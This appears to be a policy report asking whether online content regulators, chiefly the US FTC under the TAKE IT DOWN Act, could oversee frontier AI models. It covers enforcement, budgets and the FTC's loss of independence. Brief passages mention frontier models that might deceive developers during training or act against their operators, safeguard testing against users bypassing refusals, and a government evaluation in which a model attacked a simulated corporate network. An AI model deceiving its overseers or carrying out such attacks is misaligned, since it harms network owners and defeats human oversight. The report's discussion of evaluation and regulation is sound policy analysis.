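# Whether regulators of harmful online content can oversee frontier AI models

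## What content regulators do and what overseeing frontier models requires

Between 2021 and 2025, legislators in Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each passed a law that gave a public agency new duties over harmful online material. The laws differ considerably, but each includes a content-harm mandate, which is a legal duty to police particular harmful or illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material or intimate images published without the subject's consent. Generative AI then made such material easy to produce, and the agencies began writing rules for AI products and investigating AI companies.

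Over the same years, concern also grew about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model might help someone break into a company's network or make a pathogen, or might act against the wishes of the people running it. Few public bodies have legal powers to check for these risks. Content regulators are candidates for the job, at least in principle, because they already have lawyers, budgets and contacts at the big technology companies.

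The four agencies share a mandate to regulate harmful online content but otherwise have little in common. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, is the US competition and consumer-protection agency, and since May 2026 it has enforced the TAKE IT DOWN Act's rules for platforms on intimate images. In the UK, Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, and enforces the Online Safety Act. Australia's national eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) regulates only online safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. It is the only one of the four that also enforces rules for general-purpose AI models, which are set by the EU AI Act.

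### Policing harmful content

The simplest kind of content-harm regulation is removal on notice. A victim reports an image to a platform, the platform has to remove it by a deadline (48 hours under the TAKE IT DOWN Act), and the regulator takes action against platforms that don't. Much of the regulator's attention goes to how platforms handle requests. The FTC tells platforms in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) to have a clear and conspicuous removal process and to be ready to demonstrate compliance, for instance by giving each request a confirmation number. A platform that doesn't comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

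Other duties apply to a whole service, whether or not anyone complains. As Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains, providers of social media and search services in the UK must assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Services that publish pornography must also run "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom can fine providers that don't comply. Under this approach, the company studies its own product, and the regulator judges whether it did so honestly and acted on what it found.

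eSafety works in both ways. It runs four complaints schemes for individual pieces of material, and it enforces codes and standards for eight sections of the online industry. It can also make companies report on what they are doing about harm, and had sent 27 notices of that kind by October 2024, when it set all this out in eSafety's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a submission to the Australian government. One of its standards already reaches into AI models. Certain "high impact" generative AI services must regularly review and test their models to stop them producing child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. The company does the testing, and for a short list of outputs, but it is model testing under a content law.

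All of this regulation starts from a service that people use. Ofcom noted in December 2025 that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ministers and Parliament have since moved to widen the law, but the underlying approach is older than chatbots. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told a parliamentary hearing that its powers over AI lie "at the deployment and use-case level" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). In its AI strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) says it has a "bias against intervention". Firms in its sectors don't need its permission before they start using AI, as long as they believe they can manage the risks.

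### Overseeing a frontier model

Frontier oversight means that a public body checks the dangers a frontier model poses, both before and after release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, distinguishes this fairly clearly from content regulation. The law already forbids many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as stealing identities or sharing child sexual abuse material. Carnegie's proposal for preemptive regulation instead concerns systems that may soon operate with unprecedented autonomy or deceive their developers during training.

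Overseeing frontier models also involves much larger potential harms. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, US bills on frontier models define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. EU rules cover more kinds of harm, including disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

Overseeing frontier models includes capability evaluation, which uses structured tests to find out what a model can do, especially in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Safeguard testing checks whether a determined user can get past the refusals and filters the developer has added. Security assessment checks whether a thief could copy the model. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged governments to be ready to demand protection that would hold against state-level hackers, and to build the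 capacity to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

Overseeing how developers use their own models internally is the part of the job least like content regulation. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research well before customers see it. A dangerous model is already dangerous at that stage, but there is no service, user or complaint to prompt an ordinary regulator to act.

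Even incident investigation, which sounds more familiar, requires a hard decision about what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case with no physical damage that would have escaped the Act's reporting duty. In its guidelines, the Commission has tried to close this gap by interpreting "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure.

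### A deepfake and a cyberattack

Suppose someone finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a social media site and asks the site to remove it. If it is still up two days later, she can report the site to the FTC, according to the US government's Military Consumer. She can also report the site if she can't find its removal process or the process is broken. An investigator has to establish when the site received a valid request, and whether and when it removed the image and its known copies. Lawyers can dispute whether the request was valid or whether the Act covers the site, but the statute defines a breach, and the company's records contain most of what the investigator needs.

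In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wanted to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. There were no records to ask for, so staff had to build a target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, which staff estimated would take a human about 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

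From the result of 3 out of 10, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to a network. But the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the staff could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. They also expected scores to rise with a bigger token budget. A later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By then the test was no longer hard enough for the models. Two months after the first results, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) was still assessing the public evidence. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of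 cyber benchmarks.

The FTC's investigator applies a rule to a past event, while AISI's staff forecast what people could do with a model, using a test they invented and will soon have to replace. No UK law limits how good at hacking a model may be. AISI could publish its result and warn people, but it could not order Anthropic to do anything.

The example shows the two ends of the range. A risk assessment under the Online Safety Act falls somewhere between them, because there too a company predicts how its product might go wrong and an official has to decide whether to believe the prediction. If experience with content harms is useful for overseeing frontier models, the useful experience probably comes more from work like this than from counting hours.

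### The claim and its opposite

Some argue that laws against content harms prepare agencies to oversee frontier models later. In this report, "transfer" means using staff, powers, relationships or standing gained under a content-harm mandate for frontier oversight. The opposing claim is that such laws build the wrong skills or take the place of frontier rules. Hardly anyone has argued either position directly. The published arguments are mostly about laws and political attention, and they discuss agencies only briefly.

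Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article from late 2025, comes closest to stating the transfer claim. It suggests that popular measures to protect children "may also lay the groundwork for wider action". Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compares AI models to car seats, which have to pass a test before they are sold. Weiss thinks that a habit of asking what harm a product does, and how to stop it, would help with weapons risks as well. That may be true, but a law that requires an audit leaves open who is competent to read it, and a specialist in child development would understand little of a biology evaluation.

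eSafety came closer to arguing for itself as an institution. Its 2024 submission matched its existing codes to the guardrails that the government was proposing for high-risk AI. Its search engine code, for example, lined up with guardrails on accountability, risk management and testing. It warned that a standalone AI regulator might duplicate rules already in force, and it asked for "an uplift in technical skills" for existing regulators. An agency has an obvious interest in saying this. And the harms that the submission lists are deepfakes, grooming, bigotry and extremist propaganda, all of them close to what eSafety polices already. It makes a decent case that eSafety should regulate AI within online safety. It doesn't make one for frontier oversight, and wasn't trying to.

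*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more generally that regulatory capacity is probably fundamental to any regime that must keep up with a fast-changing technology. It describes this capacity as an understanding of where AI is going and where the risks come from, along with cheap or subsidised evaluations for smaller developers. A content regulator might acquire some of this capacity through its work, but removal deadlines don't require it to.

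The FTC's own chairman has lent some support to the argument that content regulators' skills don't transfer to overseeing frontier AI models. Discussing college sports at a Senate hearing in April 2026, Andrew Ferguson said that the further the agency's extra duties stray from its core competence, "the less skilled and adept and expert the FTC is". Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript* that he told the same hearing the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". His reasons were the limits of the agency's legal authority and the president's priorities, so his remark about AI is better evidence of unwillingness than of incapacity.

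Others reject the analogy with social media. The first conjecture in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* is that AI "is not especially similar to social media". In the UK, Ritchie compares frontier models to aircraft in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that if engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate its design as well as its use. An agency that had only regulated use would have to learn how to regulate design.

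The policy writer Anton Leicht is the main proponent of the displacement argument. In *AI & Child Safety*, he argues that age gates and parental controls appeal to AI companies because a narrow fix removes the pressure for regulation. Once such a rule exists, he says, a developer can respond to any new tragedy by saying that the system worked and the child, the parents or the school got round it. Leicht and Weiss both want to use public alarm about children to get broader rules, and Weiss was disappointed when California's legislature removed a safety audit from a child-safety bill. But they disagree about whether a narrow law gets legislators used to acting or lets them feel that they have already acted. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Transformer also quotes, fears a patchwork of laws for different risks and would rather put children's safety inside a federal scheme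 of transparency and audits.

The opposing claim could be only half right. An agency might learn the right things from regulating chatbots and deepfakes, but its legislature might still decide that AI has been dealt with.

### Four tests

An agency could carry its staff, powers, industry relationships and standing from regulating online content to overseeing frontier models, and each of these can be tested. History gives some support for starting with staff. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, compares a Californian AI bill with early attempts to regulate other technologies and concludes that frameworks succeed only with technical expertise, centralised oversight and ways of adapting. The need for centralised oversight complicates any plan to build on existing agencies. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that the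 UK has at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI and none dedicated to it.

To oversee frontier models, an agency needs staff who can design a capability evaluation, or at least tell a good one from a bad one. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 in AI and machine learning. At an earlier hearing, according to Computer Weekly, Ofcom's chief executive put the AI team at about 50 in a staff of some 1,350. Those are substantial numbers, but headcounts are a poor guide to whether staff have the right skills. Some of these staff have tested how easily watermarks can be removed from AI-generated images, which is technical work but far from building a computer network for a model to attack. Many people at content regulators come from, or work alongside, trust and safety, the field that works to prevent abuse on online services.

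The test for powers is whether the agency can compel a developer to hand over documents, run tests or admit inspectors, even for a model that nobody outside the company is using. A stronger test is whether it can stop a release. When a member of the committee asked three UK regulators whether any of them could refuse prior approval to a new AI product, the equality and data protection regulators said no, and Ofcom's position is clear from its strategy. Powers are the easiest of the four to supply because a legislature can grant them in one act, but it can't create a team of evaluators that way.

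Industry relationships are harder to judge, because a good one and a bad one can look alike from outside. eSafety speaks of "established and productive relationships" between companies and their regulators. The test is whether developers tell the agency things it would not otherwise find out. A regulator can also grow too comfortable with the industry it regulates and drift towards serving it, which is called regulatory capture. Enforcement, on the other hand, may damage the relationship. The UK's AI minister has called the country's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique", in ITPro's *Reports*, and that access runs through AISI, which cannot punish anyone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should stay that way, because regulatory duties would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The campaign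 group ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. If the Tony Blair Institute is right, a content regulator that has spent years fining technology companies starts at a disadvantage in winning developers' trust.

Standing covers independence from both ministers and companies, as well as public legitimacy. Content regulators make enemies in a way that model testers so far have not. eSafety regulates Elon Musk's company X, among others, and SBS reported that Musk called eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, a "censorship commissar". Transformer, however, cites polls in which 90% of the US public want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of the technology sector's growth, and 78% of the UK public want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. That is more public support than most regulators ever have, but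 it is all for protecting children, and an agency that asked to inspect an unreleased model for its hacking skills would be relying on that support for a different purpose.

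## The Federal Trade Commission and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The FTC's new duty is the narrowest of the four. Section 2 of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. The Department of Justice prosecutes those cases. The FTC enforces section 3, which requires platforms to remove such images when the victim asks. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year from then to set up a process for these requests.

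### From request to penalty

The FTC first has to show that a site is a "covered platform", which means that it serves the public and meets one of two tests. Either it mainly provides a forum for things users post, such as messages, videos or games, as social networks do, or it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business, as revenge porn sites do. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material chosen by the owner and where any comments or chat are incidental. It also covers non-profit organisations, although the FTC normally has no authority over them.

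Both tests depend on publishing or supplying images, which limits what the Act can do about AI. A company isn't covered merely because its model can make a sexual deepfake. If the model makes one for a single user in a private window, there is no forum, and the victim may never learn that there is anything to remove. The FTC could argue that a service which produces such images every day "makes them available", but a court would have to accept that reading.

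The victim, or someone authorised to act for her, must then send a signed, written request that includes enough information to find the image, a short statement that she believes in good faith it is nonconsensual, and contact details. For an AI image, the statutory test is whether a reasonable person could tell it from a real one. Nobody has to work out which model made the image or how, so an investigator can handle a deepfake case without knowing much about AI.

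The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but not for wrongly leaving one up. Platforms will therefore probably tend to remove images when a request is doubtful, which is one of the free-speech objections to the Act.

The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any "known identical copies". In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms that victims don't have to report the duplicates themselves, and it recommends hashing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a platform recognise the same file when someone uploads it again. The agency also suggests sharing hashes with other platforms through StopNCII.org or, for images of minors, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited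 Children. But if someone uses an image generator on the same photo of a victim again, it produces a new picture, and the victim probably has to file a new request.

The FTC wants platforms to do some things the Act doesn't require, such as numbering removal requests. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that the chairman's letters to platforms, which included the numbering, gave the agency's own view of the law. A number lets the victim, the platform and the investigator refer to the same request, and it makes a missed deadline easy to prove.

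### What a rule violation adds

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the FTC already had some authority over the nonconsensual sharing of intimate images. In 2018 it used its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices to sue EMP Media for disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without consent. But it mostly lacked a way to collect money from such companies.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for about forty years courts routinely ordered refunds for consumers as well. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) doesn't authorise courts to order refunds. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told the Senate Commerce Committee that its current leadership thinks the Court read the statute correctly and wants Congress to amend it.

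That left section 19, which gives the FTC two routes to refunds. If a company has broken a specific FTC consumer-protection rule, the agency can go straight to federal court. If the company has only done something unfair or deceptive in general, the agency must take a slower route, first winning a case in its own administrative process and then suing in court. Since *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), a company can also go to federal court in the middle of the administrative case to argue that the whole process is unconstitutional. Marissa Gould (2026), the agency's acting inspector general, writes in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* that the slower route is so demanding that refunds are often hard to get.

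Section 3 requires the FTC to treat a platform's failure to comply reasonably as the violation of a rule, even though the FTC never wrote one. This lets the agency seek civil penalties, which it usually can't get for a first offence under its general power. The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, so at $53,088 per violation, a site that ignored one valid request for 30 days could in principle owe about $1.6 million.

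The penalties matter more than the refunds, because a refund requires a measurable loss, while penalties under section 3 can be based on the number of violations. Gould cites the FTC's 2025 settlement with Aylo, which runs pornography sites, over the company's failure to block thousands of photos and videos that showed child sexual abuse or that people had posted without consent. The agency could not put a dollar figure on the victims' losses, and it got them no money.

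This extra enforcement power does not apply to other AI cases. If a developer misled the public about how it tests a new model, the FTC could call that deceptive, but unless the developer had also broken a rule, the agency would be limited to an injunction or the slow route. Congress could fix that by copying one sentence of section 3 into a law on frontier models. This would make it easier for the FTC to punish a developer, but would not help it determine whether the developer had done anything wrong.

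### Ten million dollars for complaints

The FTC took on the new duty while it was shrinking. Its budget had grown by nearly 40% between fiscal 2020 and 2023, and it had hired about 175 people. Congress then stopped increasing the budget. The FTC offered staff incentives to leave, and about 250 did in fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number, according to Gould. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the agency $383.6 million, roughly 10% less than the year before, and told it to spend at least $10 million of that on the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

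The FTC's own estimate of what it would need was also about $10 million. This covered a secure reporting system, procedures designed around victims, and trained staff. The system had to be "trauma-informed", meaning that reporting an image should not add to the victim's distress, and it had to handle material that is illegal to possess. At a House hearing in May 2025, FTC chairman Ferguson asked for a "segregated technology system" to keep sexual images, some of them of children, apart from the agency's ordinary case files. He also wanted prosecutors and investigators who could bear the "psychological toll" of regularly viewing such images, as CyberScoop reported in *FTC wants a new, segregated software system to police deepfake porn* (2025).

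The FTC opened the complaints site on the day enforcement began, a respectable result for an agency losing staff at that rate. The sum is also substantial for the FTC, whose whole privacy and identity protection programme costs $17.8 million a year and employs 71 people.

Hardly any of the expertise the FTC is building to enforce the Act is in AI. A system for storing dangerous evidence safely might have some use in frontier oversight, where officials might have to handle a developer's secrets or the details of a biological hazard, but the staff who run it are learning to deal with victims, platforms and evidence. The FTC's wider hiring also seems to add little AI expertise. Gould reports that by February 2026 the agency was working to bring in 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians, to serve the agency as a whole rather than the Act in particular. None of these is a technical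 computing role, though the statisticians might come closest to being useful in judging a model's test results.

Ferguson's request for fiscal 2027 would reverse the cut. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, from April 2026, requests $426.7 million and 1,183 full-time posts. The agency calls this an increase of about $1 million because it compares the request with the 2025 budget. The increase is $43 million over what Congress approved for 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, puts the approved staffing for 2026 at 1,100 posts. Ferguson had earlier told a House panel that 1,100 people would be enough, which Godoy reported for Reuters would be the agency's smallest staff in 10 years. When he defended the larger request in June 2026, he said he needed economists, paralegals and lawyers, according to MLex (2026). He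 was talking about price transparency rules, so the fact that he didn't mention engineers proves little. Still, the request has no separate line for AI or for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

An old item in the same budget document shows the risk of giving the FTC work it can't do. In 1991 Congress gave the agency several duties concerning banks and credit unions without federal deposit insurance. The FTC had neither the money nor the expertise for them, and since 1992 Congress has barred it from spending money on some or all of them, although the duties remained in law.

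### The Office of Technology

If the FTC has people who understand AI models, they are probably in its Office of Technology. The agency set up the office in early 2023 under Stephanie Nguyen, its chief technology officer. In *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, Nguyen told Popular Science that technology was changing too fast for the agency to go case by case, and that "we need to staff up".

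The office has since changed hands twice. Jake Denton, a former researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replaced Nguyen in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025). By May 2026, the FTC's list of senior staff, *Bureau Directors*, showed Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. Mark Gray, who was the agency's chief AI officer, chief information officer and chief data officer, has also left, according to GovCIO Media's *FTC CIO Mark Gray Departs After 6 Years*. Bennet's *Mark Gray Resigns as FTC CIO* (2026) reported the resignation in July. His departure probably matters less for oversight than the title "chief AI officer" suggests, because a chief AI officer in a federal agency mainly manages the agency's own use of AI.

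Outsiders can't easily tell how many technologists remain. The FTC's budget request lists the office among those that support its three bureaus but doesn't give its headcount. The request does show 38 positions for "litigation technology and analysis" in consumer protection. In December 2026 the agency's website still featured a January 2025 post by Nguyen from its technology blog. The office may still be active despite the quiet blog, since much of a technologist's work at the FTC happens inside confidential investigations. But an agency building up its knowledge of AI would normally want companies and potential recruits to know about it.

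The agency's more basic technical problems are better documented. Ferguson told the House in 2025 that the FTC couldn't store and search the large amounts of data its big cases produce, and that it paid vendors to do much of this work. The agency has since won a $14.6 million federal grant for a data analysis system, more than the estimated cost of the whole TAKE IT DOWN operation. It relies heavily on expert witnesses for technical opinions, and has been trying to spend less on them by using its own experts where it can. A frontier AI regulator could also hire outside experts for some of its work.

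The FTC has done one kind of AI work that is a little like model testing. The company Workado advertised a tool as detecting AI-written text with 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53%. The agency ordered Workado to stop making misleading claims about its products. Checking a company's claims against measurements is useful, and the same practice would apply to a developer's claims about safety. However, the FTC developed this practice over a century of false advertising cases, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not contribute to it.

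### Letters, warnings and a call for complaints

In the week before enforcement began, Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the deadline. The FTC's list of recipients includes social media companies such as Meta, TikTok and X, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, and broader technology companies such as Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. A few of these also build large AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, and there is no reason they should be, because neither mainly runs a forum for other people's posts. Under this Act, the FTC will form relationships with companies that host images. Where such a company also has an AI laboratory, the FTC will presumably still deal with its moderators and lawyers.

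On 20 May 2026, the day after enforcement began, the agency sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) quotes Ferguson as saying platforms "no longer have any excuses". The FTC (2026) says in its template for the warnings that staff have reason to believe the site is a covered platform and has failed to give people a way to request removal. It gives the operator 48 hours to get in touch about a plan to comply, and says the letter is not a formal finding.

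The warnings are the closest the agency has come to using section 3 against makers of AI tools, but staff objected only that the sites had no removal process. They could not use section 3 to object to the sites' actual business because it does not ban making the images. In theory, a nudify site could add a removal request form, honour every request within two days and continue operating. Perhaps few would do so, and a site that ignored the letter would find it hard to claim ignorance later. That helps the FTC because civil penalties depend on what a company knew or should have known. Many operators are also beyond the agency's reach. Ferguson had warned Congress a year earlier that much of this material comes from abroad, from people who are already taking "tremendous criminal risks" and are unlikely to be deterred by a civil agency.

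The public record after that is thin. In the spring the agency had promised Congress that it would open investigations and bring lawsuits as reports came in. In September it was still explaining to victims how to complain (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it scheduled a December event to teach librarians about the law (FTC, *Understanding the Take It Down Act*, 2026). By early December it appears to have filed no lawsuits under section 3. This is weak evidence of failure, since the agency's investigations are confidential and six months is not long for one. But without a lawsuit, no court has yet tested the agency's reading of "covered platform" or "reasonable efforts", and nobody outside the FTC can judge how good its investigators are.

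Prosecutors moved faster with the criminal half of the Act. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler got 15 years in prison in September 2026 for crimes that included publishing real and AI-generated sexual images and threatening violence against numerous victims. The FTC meanwhile returned to its familiar work against deceptive marketing, though in a case involving the same kind of victim as section 3. In October it sued a company that offered to rescue victims of sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish someone's intimate images. The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

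### The companion-chatbot inquiry

The FTC came closest to asking about AI models themselves in an inquiry it opened in September 2025, eight months before it could enforce section 3. It sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

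In its orders, the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, turn users' messages into replies, and design and approve the characters that people talk to. It also asked how they measure, test for and monitor harmful effects before and after release, how they limit these effects for children and teenagers, and what they tell parents. Other questions covered age limits and the use of personal information from conversations.

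A regulator of frontier models would ask several of these questions. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all develop such models, and honest answers about testing before release would reveal a good deal about how each company decides that a product is ready. But the inquiry was about how released products affect children, so a company could answer fully without disclosing whether its model could help an attacker break into a network, or how its own engineers use unreleased models. Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models, wasn't among the recipients.

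The inquiry is better evidence that the FTC could oversee frontier AI models than anything it has done under section 3, because the agency asked AI developers about their testing and could compel them to answer. But that power is decades older than the TAKE IT DOWN Act and does not depend on it. A published report would help show whether the staff could make good use of the answers. The FTC's account of its fiscal 2025 work, sent to Congress with its April 2026 budget request, describes a workshop on children and the "attention economy" and lawsuits over false claims about AI, but does not mention the chatbot inquiry. The only section 6(b) study it discusses is about the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. The agency opened that study in 2022, published interim reports in July 2024 and January 2025, and described it in 2026 as ongoing. A chatbot study at that pace would be published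 after the companies had replaced the models it examined.

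## The Federal Trade Commission after the loss of its independence

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. Five commissioners run it, no more than three from the same party, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. Until 2026, the law let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court ended that protection six weeks after the agency began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The change may have little effect on websites that host intimate images, but it matters more for frontier oversight, because a regulator would judge a handful of very large developers that a president might want to help or punish.

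### From the dismissals to the Supreme Court

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without accusing either of doing the job badly. He wrote that their "continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

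Precedent favoured Slaughter. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, except for a reason given in the statute. Slaughter's case concerned the same clause, and the lower courts mostly followed the 1935 ruling. A district court ruled for her on 17 July 2025. In Axios' *Why Rebecca Slaughter is determined to go back to the FTC* (2025), she said that she returned to the building the next day, but that another ruling removed her again the following Monday. An appeals court let her return on 2 September. She wrote several dissents within days, Fox News reported, but by 8 September she had lost the seat again, according to Fortune (2025). Two weeks later the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement and agreed to hear the case.

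On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so Congress provides officers to help. Roberts argued that these officers use the president's power and must answer to the president, who can't hold them to account without being able to dismiss them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative". Roberts replied that the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues for penalties in federal court, and that all of this is executive work. The majority overruled the 1935 decision.

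Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. In her view, the Constitution therefore left the question to Congress and the president, who had been creating independent commissions together for well over a century. She wrote that accountability to the president is a real value, but so are stability and impartiality. She pointed out that the FTC's other safeguards depended on the removal protection the majority had struck down. Without it, a president can get around the limit on party membership by firing every commissioner from the other party.

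The Court made one exception the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a 5–4 majority held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing before any dismissal, and that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause. Roberts, again writing for the Court, reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept away from political control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies seeking an exception might need a similar predecessor from the founding era. It is hard to think of one for an AI regulator.

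### The case for an independent AI regulator

A commissioner from the minority party can't outvote the majority, but can take part in a case and publish an objection to it. In September 2024, in one of its first AI cases, the FTC, then controlled by Democrats, accused a small company called Rytr of breaking the law with an AI tool that wrote customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented at length. His dissent gave the public an official account of the case's weaknesses, written by someone who had taken part in the decision. A commission with members from only one party is much less likely to produce such a document.

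Independence is also supposed to protect companies. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but warned in a separate opinion that a business out of favour with the White House might escape one agency's investigation and then face another agency's rule or prosecution. A large AI developer needs investors, electricity and customers, so it deals with several of these agencies at once. Favouritism would be just as harmful, because officials who might lose their jobs would have a reason to accept a weak safety case if a president wanted a particular company's model on the market quickly.

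This has some precedent outside AI. TechFreedom, a technology policy group that filed briefs supporting the FTC's independence, accuses the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of using merger reviews to extract editorial changes from media companies, including the appointment of a "bias ombudsman" at CBS. It argues that neither party can be sure its opponents won't use the regulatory state against it.

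The protection was never complete, however. Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* notes that presidents already chose the FTC's chairman, who appoints the heads of its bureaus, and that the agency's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Independence also did not guarantee expertise. Gorsuch recalls that Humphrey was a failed Senate candidate with close ties to timber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. A rule protecting commissioners from the president would cover those who are too friendly with AI developers as well as those who are conscientious.

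### The case for presidential control

Roberts's main argument is that presidential control makes the FTC accountable to voters. If the agency treats an AI company badly or ignores a dangerous one, voters can't remove a commissioner, but they can remove a president. The argument has some force for frontier models, where a regulator might have to decide how much risk the public should bear in exchange for new medicines or cheaper software, and expertise can inform that decision but not settle it. But a presidential election covers hundreds of issues, and few people are likely to vote based on how the FTC handled a safety test. Voters would also struggle to judge a decision that depended on confidential evidence.

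A second advantage is speed. The majority quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that a single executive acts with more "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a council. Acting faster would help a regulator keep up with new models, which appear every few months.

Presidential control might also help the regulator work with the security agencies. To decide whether a model is too useful to hackers, officials would want to know what foreign hackers can already do, and intelligence agencies hold much of that information. A president can order those agencies to share it and can settle their disputes with the regulator. But independence need not prevent such cooperation. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose independence the ruling threatens, and Congress had made that commission independent even though nuclear technology has obvious security risks.

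### The White House and the FTC's AI policy

Well before the Court ruled, the White House instructed the FTC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review all FTC final orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The settlement with Rytr was the first of these orders to be set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

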